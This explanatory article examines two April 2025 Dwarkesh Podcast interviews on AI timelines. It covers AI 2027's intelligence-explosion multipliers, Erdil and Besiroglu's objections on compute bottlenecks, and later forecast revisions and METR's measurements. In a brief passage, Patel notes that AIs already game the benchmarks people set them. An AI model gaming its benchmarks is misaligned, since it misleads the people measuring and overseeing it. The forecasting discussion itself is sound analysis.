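# The April 2025 Dwarkesh Podcast interviews on AI 2027 and on AGI decades away

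## The two interviews, the four guests and their forecasts

In April 2025 Dwarkesh Patel released two episodes of his long-form interview podcast about how soon AI will be able to do the work people do and how the world will change once it can. On 3 April Daniel Kokotajlo and Scott Alexander presented *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over AI research in 2027 and far surpasses human ability within about a year. On 17 April Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the full automation of remote work around 2045. They rejected the sudden takeoff in *AI 2027*, but they too expected the economy to eventually grow many times faster than it does today.

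The disagreement is odd because the guests mostly share their evidence. As Patel remarked in the second episode, Erdil and Besiroglu had looked at the same papers and numbers as people who expect artificial general intelligence in 2027, and had come to a totally different conclusion. (Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means AI that matches humans across nearly all cognitive work.)

### The host and the guests

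In *2027 Intelligence Explosion*, Patel interviewed Kokotajlo and Alexander on the day they published their scenario. Kokotajlo directs the AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario. He worked at OpenAI until 2024, and when he left he refused to sign a promise not to criticise the company, even though refusing put millions of dollars of his equity at risk. Alexander writes the blog Astral Codex Ten and previously wrote Slate Star Codex. In his Astral Codex Ten post *Introducing AI 2027*, he wrote that he had volunteered part-time since October 2024, helping with writing and publicity, and disclaimed credit for the forecast itself. The dates he defends in the interview are therefore usually Kokotajlo's. The other three authors, Eli Lifland, Thomas Larsen and Romeo Dean, did not appear.

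Erdil and Besiroglu had just left Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on trends in machine learning and builds forecasts from them. They left to start Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Patel introduced both as having been "running Epoch AI", though only Besiroglu had helped found it. Epoch AI's launch announcement named a founding team of seven, with Jaime Sevilla as director and Besiroglu as associate director, and did not include Erdil. Besiroglu told Patel that he and Erdil met on a chat server for Metaculus, a forecasting site, while Besiroglu was a graduate student at Cambridge and Erdil was studying computer science in Ankara. He said Erdil knew more about economic growth than his fellow students at Cambridge did, and that he eventually hired Erdil. Fortune gave Epoch AI's founding year as 2022 and reported that Matthew Barnett, another Epoch researcher,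 was also leaving for Mechanize.

Patel is an angel investor in Mechanize, which he disclosed on the second episode's page. Mechanize gains if people believe that automating work is enormously valuable, so his investment is a reason to discount the pair's growth forecast. It is much less of a reason to discount their dates, since a company that sells automation has little reason to tell investors that the finished product is twenty years away. Alexander took Kokotajlo's willingness to lose his equity as a strong sign of honesty and competence. It is good evidence that Kokotajlo is sincere, but weaker evidence that he is right.

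The episodes were separate interviews, and Patel argued against both pairs. With Kokotajlo and Alexander, he was sceptical of an intelligence explosion, the rapid growth in AI ability that would follow if AI took over AI research. He admitted that he had changed his mind about it three or four times while preparing. Two weeks later, he argued the case for an explosion to Erdil and Besiroglu, citing Kokotajlo's survey of AI researchers about how they would fare with a thirtieth of their computing power. Erdil and Besiroglu could therefore answer Kokotajlo's arguments, in Patel's paraphrase, but Kokotajlo and Alexander never heard theirs, so Kokotajlo may have had replies to objections that the first episode leaves unanswered.

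### What each guest forecast

Alexander summarised the scenario for Patel as AGI in 2027 and potentially superintelligence in 2028. Kokotajlo used "superintelligence" to mean systems better than the best humans at everything, including learning on the job. The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, which builds AI that is good at coding and uses it to speed up its own research. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) has two endings, one in which the companies race on and one in which they slow down. In the copy that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, OpenBrain's systems go during 2027 from mostly doing a research engineer's job to outclassing all humans at all tasks. The team called this roughly its median guess for the pace, and thought it plausible that progress could be up to five times slower or faster.

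The year in the title, 2027, was the mode of a spread of possible dates, meaning the single most likely year. The median, the date by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, was later because the spread has a long tail running into the 2030s and beyond. On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander reported that Kokotajlo's median had moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing, and suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario", one with about a one in five chance of things going that fast or faster. Lifland's median for AGI was 2031, according to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, a post written after several newspapers had treated 2027 as a confident prediction. AI Futures Project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025), one of the supporting documents, covers the scenario's first milestone, the superhuman coder,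 an AI that does the coding part of AI research better than the best engineers. It arrives in 2027 in the scenario, but the forecasters' medians for it were 2028, 2030 and 2033, and two of the three ranges ran past 2050.

While discussing how quickly superintelligent AI could build things, Alexander told Patel that there was "only like 20% chance things go as fast as our scenario says". He called that pace "Daniel's estimate". He found it plausible enough to prepare for and was defending it against people who would rule it out. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2028, and Alexander expected it later, so the first episode's guests did not both expect AGI in 2027.

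In the second episode, Patel asked for a date for the "drop-in remote worker", an AI that can do everything a person can do in a remote job. Erdil answered around 2045. Besiroglu asked whether the AI had to do most remote tasks or all of them, and Erdil said he meant "literally everything". By that definition, Besiroglu would shorten the wait by five years or by 20%, which gives 2040 or 2041. They reached these dates by counting the major abilities AI still lacked and asking how much more computing power each might take.

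Erdil's answer of 2045 was twenty years away in April 2025, but the episode's title puts AGI 30 years off. Moments after hearing the answer, Patel asked why it would take "another 30", and nobody corrected him. Anyone who cites the episode for a thirty-year forecast is relying on its title rather than on Erdil's answer.

Most of the gap between 2028 and 2045 is real, although it is partly due to the two pairs dating different things. "Literally everything" is a strict test, and an AI could transform AI research while still failing at many remote jobs. But by the end of 2027, the AI in the scenario beats people at all tasks, including remote jobs.

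### Compute, algorithms and orders of magnitude

All four guests talk about AI progress in terms of computing power, or "compute". Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Researchers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single calculation such as adding or multiplying two numbers. Besiroglu guessed that a human brain uses roughly 10^24 FLOP to learn what it knows, a figure that AI training runs had recently passed.

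Numbers like these grow so quickly that forecasters count in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Besiroglu told Patel that training compute had risen by nine or ten orders of magnitude between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and the biggest models of 2025. That is a one- to ten-billionfold increase over thirteen years, or an average of five- or sixfold a year. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's new datacenters can train a model with a thousand times (three orders of magnitude) more compute than GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model.

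The other source of progress is better algorithms, which improve what AI can do with a given amount of computing power. AI 2027, in Manuel's copy, attributes about half of current AI progress to them. This algorithmic progress includes small savings as well as changes of approach, such as the move from game-playing programs to language models. Alexander put the rate at a doubling every year or so. Besiroglu thought that running a model with the abilities of the original GPT-4 had become perhaps a hundred times cheaper. Gains from the two sources multiply, so a laboratory that uses ten times the compute, with algorithms that need half as much, gets results that would previously have taken twenty times the compute.

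Much of the argument between the two pairs concerns this split between compute and algorithms. More compute requires more chips, power stations and factories, which take years to build, while a better algorithm can run on chips a company already owns. The year of rapid progress in Kokotajlo's forecast depends on algorithms improving very quickly while the supply of chips grows at its usual rate. Erdil and Besiroglu doubted that algorithms could improve much faster than hardware, because researchers need hardware to test their ideas.

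### Earlier forecasts, and how the dates have moved

Kokotajlo's reputation as a forecaster rests largely on "What 2026 Looks Like", a 2021 blog post, written before ChatGPT existed, that described the next five years of AI. Alexander told Patel that Kokotajlo had got it almost exactly right. Kokotajlo thought this oversold the post, and said he got some things right and some wrong but it had held up well overall. Two of the misses that Alexander listed on Astral Codex Ten were events that came sooner than predicted. The United States restricted chip exports to China in late 2022, where Kokotajlo had expected mid-2024, and AI beat humans at the board game Diplomacy in 2022, where he had expected 2025. The rise in AI-generated propaganda that he predicted did not happen.

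This record is impressive, but it is less useful for predicting 2027. Kokotajlo had meant the post to run to AGI. He deleted the 2027 chapter because the automation of AI research was starting to take off in his draft and he found it too confusing to predict. Existing trends continued through the years he got right, so those years do not test how well he can predict what happens when AI speeds up its own development. *AI 2027* likewise describes its forecast through 2026 as substantially better grounded than the rest.

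Kokotajlo and Erdil had already argued about dates in November 2023, when they spent three hours on a written dialogue, *AI Timelines*, with Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy. They discussed when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo's median forecast was 4 years away, Cotra's was 13 and Erdil's was 40.

Erdil did not think the others' models were bad. Those models estimate how much compute AGI needs and when the world will have it, and Erdil said that if he trusted them completely he would end up about where Cotra was. But he gave only a 50% chance that in thirty years he would look back and think they had captured most of what mattered. In the other half of his forecast, more compute is not enough, nobody has a concrete plan for what to do instead, and AGI could take a very long time. He was also generally wary of arguments with wild conclusions, which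 Kokotajlo considered a worse guide to truth than models and debate.

Kokotajlo and Cotra disagreed over how much training an AI would need on long tasks. Kokotajlo thought a small amount would be enough. He imagined training on 100 trillion examples of predicting the next moment, plus at most 100 million examples of tasks lasting a million seconds, or about twelve days. Cotra expected it to take more compute and more tinkering, partly because useful products had arrived later than she had predicted. Kokotajlo agreed that he had been wrong about the products, and thought this implied a delay of a few years.

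In the dialogue, Erdil's forecast of 40 years pointed to 2063. In the April 2025 interviews, seventeen months later, he said 2045, even though the test was now harder, requiring everything instead of 99%. Kokotajlo went from 2027 to 2028. The gap between their forecasts shrank from 36 years to 17, nearly all because Erdil's moved earlier.

On Epoch AI's podcast, released on 28 March 2025, Erdil and Barnett discussed when economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running. Erdil said in about 35 years, and Barnett said in 10 to 15. Erdil's answer puts that growth around 2060, some fifteen years after the date he gave Patel for AI that can do every remote job. Perhaps he expected physical work to hold the economy back for that long. Or both dates may be rough answers to spoken questions, and not reliable to within a decade.

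The forecasts kept changing after the interviews. AI Futures Project recorded that by January 2026 Kokotajlo's median for AGI had moved later, to December 2030. In November 2026, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which Kokotajlo co-wrote, forecast that AI able to take over from a company's human researchers would probably arrive in 2027 after all, unless someone deliberately slowed progress. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reported that Patel now expected superintelligence by 2030. Later that month Patel (2026) hosted Kokotajlo and Erdil together on the podcast, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, and found that they agreed on more than he had expected. Erdil's median for full automation was now 2040. He put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at around 20%, while Kokotajlo put it at more than 50%.

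### What all four expected

Nobody in either episode thought that AI would stall permanently or become just another useful technology. Kokotajlo and colleagues opened AI 2027 by predicting that superhuman AI would have a greater impact over the next decade than the Industrial Revolution. Besiroglu also used the Industrial Revolution as a model, in his case for the way many industries change together.

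The two pairs may not have differed much on how much work remained. Alexander told Patel that one could think of the scenario's timeline as 2070 or 2100, with the last 50 to 70 years of progress happening in 2027 and 2028. On that view, he and Kokotajlo saw at least as much work remaining as Erdil did, but disagreed with him about whether AI could do it in a year or two.

All four guests expected the change to be fast once it came. In the AI 2027 scenario, AI has automated most of the economy by about 2029. Erdil and Besiroglu gave later dates but still expected explosive growth, meaning about 30% a year or more, compared with about 3% today. An economy growing at 30% a year doubles in less than three years, compared with about 23 years at 3%.

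## AI 2027's estimates of how much AI would speed up AI research

In Kokotajlo and Alexander's scenario, decades of progress happen in about a year because AI speeds up AI research. They measured the speed-up with a "progress multiplier", the number of months people without AI would need to make the algorithmic progress a company makes in one month with it. Patel found a multiplier of 5 plausible, but he could not see how a company would get from there to 1,000 within a year.

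### From a superhuman coder to a superintelligent researcher

Kokotajlo replied that the forecast considers one milestone at a time. *Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), the supplement that covers this part of the scenario, starts from the superhuman coder. With 5% of its compute, a company could run 30 times as many of these AIs as it has human researchers, and each would finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. People would still choose the experiments. The next milestone is the superhuman AI researcher, which would also choose experiments. It would match the best human researcher and have the same advantages in speed and numbers. The superintelligent AI researcher comes next, and would be twice as far above the company's best researcher as that person is above the median one. Artificial superintelligence, the last milestone, would have a similar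 lead over people at every cognitive task.

For each gap between milestones, they first estimated how long people would take to cross it without AI's help and without more chips. Then they divided by the speed-up that AI would be providing at that stage. These were their median estimates:

| Milestone | Work left to the next milestone, for people alone | Progress multiplier | Calendar time to the next milestone | Date in the scenario |
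|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder | 4 years, with a 15% chance of none | 5 | 0.3 years | March 2027 |
| Superhuman AI researcher | 19 years | 25 | 0.3 years | August 2027 |
| Superintelligent AI researcher | 95 years | 250 | 0.16 years | November 2027 |
| Artificial superintelligence | – | 2,000 | – | December 2027 |

The division is slightly complicated because the multiplier rises during the work. The 19 years of human work between the second and third milestones would take nine months at a steady multiplier of 25, or four weeks at a steady 250. If the multiplier climbs smoothly from 25 to 250 as the work gets done, it takes about three and a half months, which agrees with the 0.3 years in the table. The three gaps between milestones contain 118 years of human work in total, and Kokotajlo and Lifland's median estimate for completing all of it was about a year.

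In the interview, Kokotajlo gave Patel the supplement's multipliers of 5 and 25. He could not remember the figure for the superintelligent researcher and guessed "hundreds or maybe like 1000x". The supplement has 250, which matches the low end of his guess. He also described his guess as an overall speed-up, whereas all the supplement's multipliers are for algorithms alone.

The ranges around these medians are very wide. The 80% interval for the last gap runs from 2.4 years of human work to a million years, though Kokotajlo and Lifland thought the top of it was probably too high. Four professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch expected slower progress. Their median for the first gap was a little over half a year, and three of them estimated a year for the second.

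Small changes to the inputs also change the estimate a lot. Kokotajlo and Lifland got 19 years by assuming that it takes ten years of research to build an AI equal to the company's median researcher and five more to match the best one. Those five years multiply total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The next gap is twice as large, so the total has to grow by a factor of 1.5 twice more, to about 34 years, which requires another 19 years of research. If matching the best researcher took ten years instead of five, the same calculation would give 60 years.

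### Where the multipliers came from

A superhuman coder would make coding perhaps a hundred times faster, but researchers would still have to wait for experiments to run and decide what to try next. Kokotajlo and Lifland listed ways such fast coding could help a laboratory that was short of compute. It could give all its chips to the most promising project for a while, since that team would no longer leave them idle while it wrote code (1.5 to 3 times faster). It could also run smaller experiments (1.2 to 2), catch bugs before they wasted a run (1.2 to 2) and test more things at once (1.1 to 1.5). The AIs would all be copies of one another and might share blind spots, which could reduce the speed by up to a fifth. These factors multiply to 5.8, and Kokotajlo and Lifland settled on an overall speedup of 5.

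The same method gave a speedup of 417 times for the superhuman AI researcher. AI 2027 set that figure aside because it seemed too high, and used two other methods. The first started with every researcher working 30 times faster on the same stock of chips. Based on a poll of researchers about working with less compute, AI 2027 estimated that this would make progress 7 times faster. It multiplied that by 3 for having 30 times as many workers and by 2.5 for making everyone as good as the best, then took off roughly half for the lack of diversity, which gave 26. The second method used a survey of five current or former employees of leading AI companies. They imagined 30 fast copies of each colleague and guessed, on average, that overall AI progress would go 5 times faster. Doubling that to get the figure for algorithms and multiplying by the same 2.5 gave about 24.

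Both methods use the 2.5, so their close agreement is less surprising than Kokotajlo and Lifland found it. The 2.5 is Kokotajlo and Lifland's own estimate, which they lowered from the result of a survey of eight friends who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. They also kept the 5 from a method whose next result they rejected, an awkward choice that they listed among the analysis's limitations.

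The step from 25 to 250 depends on the same eight people's estimates of how much faster research would go if everyone at their company were as good as the best person there rather than the median one. Their median estimate was 6.25 times, or 3.25 times for research taste alone, meaning skill at choosing experiments and learning from the results. A superintelligent researcher is defined as better than the best human by twice the gap between the best and the median. Applying the 3.25 multiplier twice gives roughly ten, which takes 25 to 250.

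Nobody has seen a researcher that good, so the 250x estimate is extrapolation. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that human research ability shows no sign of levelling off near the top, and that human minds are a small part of the range of possible minds. They compared themselves to a caveman who wades into the sea, finds it getting too deep to walk, and wonders how deep it is miles out. A reader could accept the 5x and even the 25x speedups and still have no idea whether 250x is right. Without the 250x speedup, the forecast has no year in which a century of work gets done. In December 2025, Kokotajlo and Lifland added a disclaimer that the forecast relied substantially on intuitive judgement.

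### How five times becomes two and a half

Patel asked Kokotajlo when the AI of 2025 would have arrived if superhuman coders had existed in 2017. Kokotajlo answered that people would still have had to make every discovery since then, including that language models work at all, but they might have made them five times faster. Compute would have kept growing at its usual pace, so he estimated that overall progress would have been 2.5 times as fast as normal. He did not name a year, but eight years of progress at that speed would take a little over three, so the AI of 2025 would have arrived in 2020.

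His 2.5 is a little lower than one would expect. AI 2027 attributes about half of AI progress to algorithms and the rest mostly to compute. If the two halves count equally, and one runs at five times its normal speed while the other stays at one, the average is

0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3.

To get 2.5, algorithms need a smaller weight *w*:

5*w* + (1 − *w*) = 2.5, so *w* = 0.375.

Kokotajlo most likely just halved the 5. *Takeoff Forecast* uses halving as a shortcut for high multipliers, where it makes little difference. At 25, for example, halving gives 12.5 and the average gives 13. At 5, the shortcut is less accurate because it leaves out the progress that continues to come from compute. If this is an error, it makes his answer slightly too cautious.

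### Twenty people or a million

Patel doubted that a shortage of researchers was holding AI back, having heard from friends at the labs that the core team for pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a language model, was 20 to 30 people. Patel argued that if more people would help, Google could move its smartest staff onto the problem, and OpenAI could hire every Harvard mathematics PhD and train them in six months. People used to say that Napoleon was worth 40,000 soldiers, but Patel said that ten Napoleons would not have been worth 400,000, and asked why a million AI researchers should be different.

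Kokotajlo agreed with most of this. He said AI research depends on the research taste of the people in charge, the number of researchers, how fast each one thinks, and the compute available for experiments. He accepted that adding researchers in parallel brings "massive diminishing returns", but said these were already factored into the multiplier of 25. By mid-2027 the scenario has hundreds of thousands of AI researchers, and adding more does almost nothing. Thinking speed helps for longer, rising from about 20 to 90 times human speed during the story, but then it stops mattering too. Because the stock of chips grows slowly, the later multipliers depend mainly on taste.

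The small teams that Patel described fit this view fairly well. If taste matters far more than headcount, a company should keep its core team small and pay the members a great deal, and Kokotajlo and Lifland cited the very high pay of top researchers as evidence for it. But a company limited by compute would also keep its team small, so team size cannot settle whether better taste would make up for a lack of chips, which Erdil and Besiroglu disputed.

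A more formal version of the bottleneck objection uses Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about how much speeding up part of a job can speed up the whole. This argument holds that if researchers spend 10% of their time on something AI cannot speed up, research can never go more than ten times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that this assumes researchers keep doing the same work. An AI that chose much better experiments could more than double the rate of progress even if each one took as long to run as before.

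They are right about that, but "much better" would have to mean a very large improvement. Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days*, an outside critique of the scenario, describes one way to reach a speed-up of 2,500 times, which combines four improvements that would each be a remarkable achievement. The AIs would choose experiments ten times better, learn five times as much from each, avoid bugs that would otherwise have wasted half of them, and run every experiment on a twenty-fifth of the compute.

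Patel asked for a historical case in which one input to production had grown much faster than the others and output had still risen sharply. Kokotajlo, who said he was improvising, suggested the Industrial Revolution, when machinery and buildings began to grow much faster than the population. Patel also wondered whether AIs confined to a datacenter would lack the data they needed to learn. Kokotajlo thought they would find most of it there, because AI research takes place on the company's own servers and the AIs could learn from the results of their experiments. Patel pointed out that AIs already game the benchmarks people set them. Kokotajlo said they could build new benchmarks, but conceded that the whole process might go wrong without contact with the outside world.

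### Starting from one in ten thousand

Patel's more general worry was that an intelligence explosion is such a wild prediction that one might start by giving it a 0.01% chance, and then ask for extremely strong evidence before treating it as the most likely outcome.

Alexander denied that "nothing happens" was a neutral starting assumption, because algorithms had been doubling in efficiency every year or so and something would have to stop that trend. He added that research already went perhaps a thousand times faster than in the Palaeolithic. When Patel objected that earlier transitions had been smoother than the one in the scenario, Alexander said that economists lack the data to tell whether past growth followed one accelerating curve or came in jumps. On the single-curve view, growth fell behind around 1960 because population growth, which had supplied ever more people to have ideas,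 stopped accelerating. AIs that do research would remove that limit. Kokotajlo said the multiplier in the scenario also rises continuously, and that the real question was how fast.

This answers the 0.01% figure well but gives little support for 2027. A trend of yearly doublings is a reason to expect more yearly doublings, and the history Alexander described took centuries. The case for fitting that much change into a single year still depends on the multipliers.

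### Two hundred and fifty years of office politics

Patel thought that even individually brilliant AIs would have to learn to work together. Humans on the savannah 200,000 years ago were already cleverer than other animals, but they could not have invented the joint-stock company without a very long period of trial and error. A million AIs, constantly copied and running at high speed, would form an organisation unlike any that people have managed.

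Alexander thought AIs would find it easier to cooperate. Ants and bees cooperate closely because evolution gave the members of a colony the same interests, and he thought a company could similarly train its AIs to share a goal, such as the success of the research programme. He said the AIs would also have read all the management books. Kokotajlo added that they could start with the arrangements people already use, such as a hierarchy and a Slack workspace.

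The scenario gives them six to eight months to sort this out. Kokotajlo asked Patel how long it should take, and Patel suggested five years. Kokotajlo answered that five years at 50 times human speed is 250 years of thinking, long enough for empires to rise and fall. He could imagine the process taking 18 months, or only two, instead of six.

The figure of 250 years is too generous. AIs can hold meetings at 50 times human speed, but thinking faster does not make a training run finish sooner, and Kokotajlo had just named experiment compute as one of the two things that would limit them. If finding out which kind of organisation works means training the AIs and testing the organisation on real research, the speed of the chips limits much of that work. Still, Patel's five years was also a guess, and organisational problems do not seem the most likely thing to stop an intelligence explosion.

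### What AI was adding in practice

In April 2025 there was very little evidence of how much AI helped the people who build it. A senior AI researcher had just told Patel over lunch that AI saved four to eight hours a week in areas the researcher knew well, and about 24 hours a week in unfamiliar ones. Kokotajlo found this easy to believe, since much of the work in an unfamiliar area is looking things up. Erdil doubted the claim in the second episode. Someone who works 50 hours a week and saves another 24 would get about one and a half times as much done.

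Erdil's doubt soon looked reasonable. In early 2025, METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, ran a randomised trial in which experienced open-source programmers did some of their tasks with AI and some without. They took 19% longer with AI, but afterwards believed it had made them about 20% faster. Since programmers can misjudge whether AI speeds them up or slows them down, one researcher's estimate over lunch is weak evidence.

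A newer METR study, cited by AI Futures Project, found that AI made developers 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast. METR thought this was too low, because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to join a study in which they might have to work without it. Anthropic staff surveyed in April 2026 estimated their own speed-up at 4 times on average. METR (2026) had reviewed an earlier staff survey that Anthropic used in its February risk report, and thought it provided little evidence about risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic framed the questions. By August 2026, Kokotajlo estimated a speed-up of 2 times for coding.

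Coding is only part of research. Kokotajlo told Patel that the scenario's AIs in the first half of 2027 are superb coders but still lack research taste. In August 2026, AI Futures Project cited preliminary results from P-Zero Research in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste. The results cover only tasks whose answers can be checked, but Lifland raised his estimate of how fast AI's taste was improving partly because of them.

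Anthropic also published a graph of how far AI had automated the company's research and development tasks over time. Lifland and colleagues extended the trend and projected a superhuman AI researcher in late 2027. But such a graph doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

The most important measurement came in November 2026, after METR had spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reported METR's finding that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks at about twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 times or 3 times. It guessed that AI's help accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) noted that METR was confident that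 faster growth in training compute was not the explanation.

There are good reasons to be cautious about this number. METR relied mainly on an index of benchmark scores, and its estimates of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. When it included models from other companies, the figure fell to 1.4. Perhaps Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, which would exaggerate the improvement since, or perhaps other companies tune their models more closely to benchmarks. Outsiders cannot easily judge, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that mattered. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes the company as saying it did so to protect information that could speed up other AI developers.

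Anthropic's view was similar. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says the company publicly reported in August that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though less than twofold. In a private version of that report, the company's central estimate was just under twofold, and it thought the true figure was more likely to be below that estimate than above it.

Comparing this with the scenario requires separating AI's contribution from everything else. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI was making overall progress 1.7 times faster. If algorithms and compute contribute equally and compute grows as usual, algorithms must be improving about 2.4 times faster, because the average of 2.4 and 1 is 1.7. That is about half the fivefold speedup that AI 2027 attributes to a superhuman coder. If METR's lower figure of 1.4 is more accurate, the same calculation gives only about 1.6.

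### The forecast's revisions

AI 2027's forecast changed several times as this evidence came in. The milestone being forecast also changed, which makes the dates easy to confuse.

The biggest change came in December 2025, when AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full coding automation three to five years later than the model behind AI 2027. Using Lifland's estimates, the predicted arrival of the superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031 between the most similar versions of the two models. About two of those five years came from smaller speed-ups in AI research before coding is fully automated. The old model assumed that if AI doubled the pace of software research, the pace would stay doubled, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. It also overestimated the speed-up from AIs that come before the superhuman coder, partly because of a bug.

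Slower growth in chips and staff added another year, and new estimates of how quickly AI was learning to do longer tasks added about one more. Including experiment compute, which the old timelines model had left out, added the final year. Erdil and Besiroglu had stressed this limit, so the revision moved closer to their view on this point. AI Futures Project said it had changed its views more because of fixes to the model than because of new evidence.

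The multiplier also grows more slowly after full automation in the new model. In the AI 2027 model, each doubling of the multiplier took about 0.7 times as long as the one before, so an explosion followed almost automatically. The new model includes the case where AI does all the research and only its research taste keeps improving. With Lifland's median estimates, each doubling would then take 20% longer than the last, and the explosion would fade unless more chips arrived. The doublings still got faster in 38% of the simulations. The new model does let the supply of chips grow, so a takeoff could be quick even if better taste alone didn't make the doublings faster.

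The December model also introduced a new milestone, the automated coder, which is a somewhat lower bar than the superhuman coder. An AI company that had one would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. At the end of 2025, Kokotajlo's median forecast for reaching this milestone was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) soon moved both dates earlier, to mid-2028 for Kokotajlo and mid-2030 for Lifland. The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had been doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half as they had thought. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo. He now thought an automated coder would need to manage tasks that take a person one year, down from his earlier figure of three.

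In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared their scenario with events. They found in February that measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as the scenario predicted, and later raised this estimate to about 75%.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) moved the dates slightly earlier again in August and added a simpler way of estimating them. It extrapolates the speed that AI adds to coding, using the time that added speed takes to double. Kokotajlo estimated that engineers with AI's help worked at 2 times their unaided speed, so the added speed was 1. According to AI Futures Project, he also estimated that the added speed doubles every five months and that an automated coder requires 20 times the unaided speed, or an added speed of 19. Going from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which leads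 to the spring of 2028. Forecasts based on task length and on company revenue gave similar dates, which made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident. However, he chose the inputs to all three forecasts himself, and the authors admitted that they might have subconsciously leaned towards the answers they expected.

Within a week of METR publishing its assessment, the forecast had changed again. The November update by Lifland and colleagues is mostly about the superhuman AI researcher, the second milestone in the original scenario, rather than the automated coder. Kokotajlo had previously given the superhuman AI researcher a 50% chance of arriving before 2029, but now all the authors thought 2027 likely. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would arrive before 2028. Their simpler methods gave dates between July 2027 and the middle of 2028. Their full model,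 adjusted to fit a 1.7-fold speed-up, had a median of February 2027.

In August, even Kokotajlo's version of that model, the most aggressive of the group's, had put the chance of a 1.7-times speed-up by November at less than 4%. The December 2025 revision pushed the dates back largely by lowering the speed-ups before full automation, so it may have lowered them too far. But the biggest single reason for the change was METR's report, which covers one company and mostly tasks with clear answers. The gap from the August model's forecast would have been much smaller with the 1.4 that METR got from all developers' models.

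## Research with one-thirtieth of the computing power

In the second episode, Patel cited Kokotajlo's survey to show how much AI researchers could do with a limited supply of chips. He said the researchers expected to make a third of their normal progress with a thirtieth of their compute.

The scenario's AIs work 30 times faster than a person, so they do 30 days of research while the chips do one day of computing. Each day of research therefore gets one-thirtieth of the compute that a person would have had. If an AI makes a third of the usual progress on each of those days, it makes 30 × 1/3 = 10 days of progress per calendar day. The shortage of chips cuts the speed-up from thirtyfold to tenfold, which is still very large.

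Patel then misstated the figures as a tenth of the compute and progress that "only goes down one third". A drop of a third leaves two-thirds of normal progress, and a tenth of the compute corresponds to AIs only ten times faster than people, so his version gives a speed-up of 6.7 instead of 10.

### What the polls asked

Neither version matches the polls that Kokotajlo and Lifland describe in their takeoff supplement, though Patel's garbled version happens to be closer than his first. The polls asked AI researchers how much faster they would work with ten times as much compute, and how much slower with a tenth, not a thirtieth. On Twitter, 185 people answered the question about extra compute, and the median answer was between 1.2 and 2 times as fast. Six AI safety researchers answered both questions on Slack. Their median answers were 1.18 times as fast with ten times the compute, and 60%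 as fast with a tenth.

Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered the 60% to 40% because they thought safety researchers needed less compute than people who build the most advanced models. Then they extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute and got 22%. Multiplying that by 30 gives the speed-up of about 7 that they used in their multiplier of 25.

Very little data supports that 7. The six answers about having a tenth of the compute ranged from 20% of normal speed to 100%. If each further cut in compute slows research in the same proportion, the most pessimistic answer implies that AIs working 30 times faster would speed up progress by a factor of less than 3, and the most optimistic implies the full 30. Kokotajlo and Lifland admitted that the polls were informal and small, but thought they were "better than nothing".

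Erdil had a more basic objection, which would apply to a poll of any size. A researcher who loses most of their compute still benefits from what colleagues and competitors discover with theirs. The forecast depends on what happens when everyone is short of compute, and Erdil told Patel that no one had ever run that experiment on a whole company or industry. Besiroglu also distrusted researchers' accounts of where progress comes from. He said they often credit a nice idea from physics or statistics after the fact, because reviewers find that story more compelling.

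### Cheaper models, more researchers

Besides the survey, Patel based his case for an intelligence explosion on a feedback loop in which AIs find ways to run AI models with less computing power. A company can then run more AI researchers on the same chips, and they find further improvements. Training also takes less computing power, so a test that needs a model the size of GPT-4 takes much less than it did in 2023, and the company can run more tests. Patel added that much of AI research is unglamorous work that many AIs could do at once, such as tuning low-level code or building training environments.

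Besiroglu thought the logic "seems fine", but he wanted to know how fast ideas get harder to find. Past discoveries make researchers more productive but leave fewer easy discoveries to make. Economists measure the balance with the returns to research effort, or *r*, which is the number of times software efficiency doubles when the total research done so far doubles.

If AIs do all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, each doubling of software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers. If *r* is 1, each doubling takes twice as much research as the one before. The doubled workforce finishes it in the same time, so efficiency grows exponentially at a steady rate. If *r* is 2, each doubling takes only 1.4 times as much research as the last and about 70% of the time, so progress keeps accelerating. If *r* is 0.5, each doubling takes four times as much research and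 twice as long, so progress slows.

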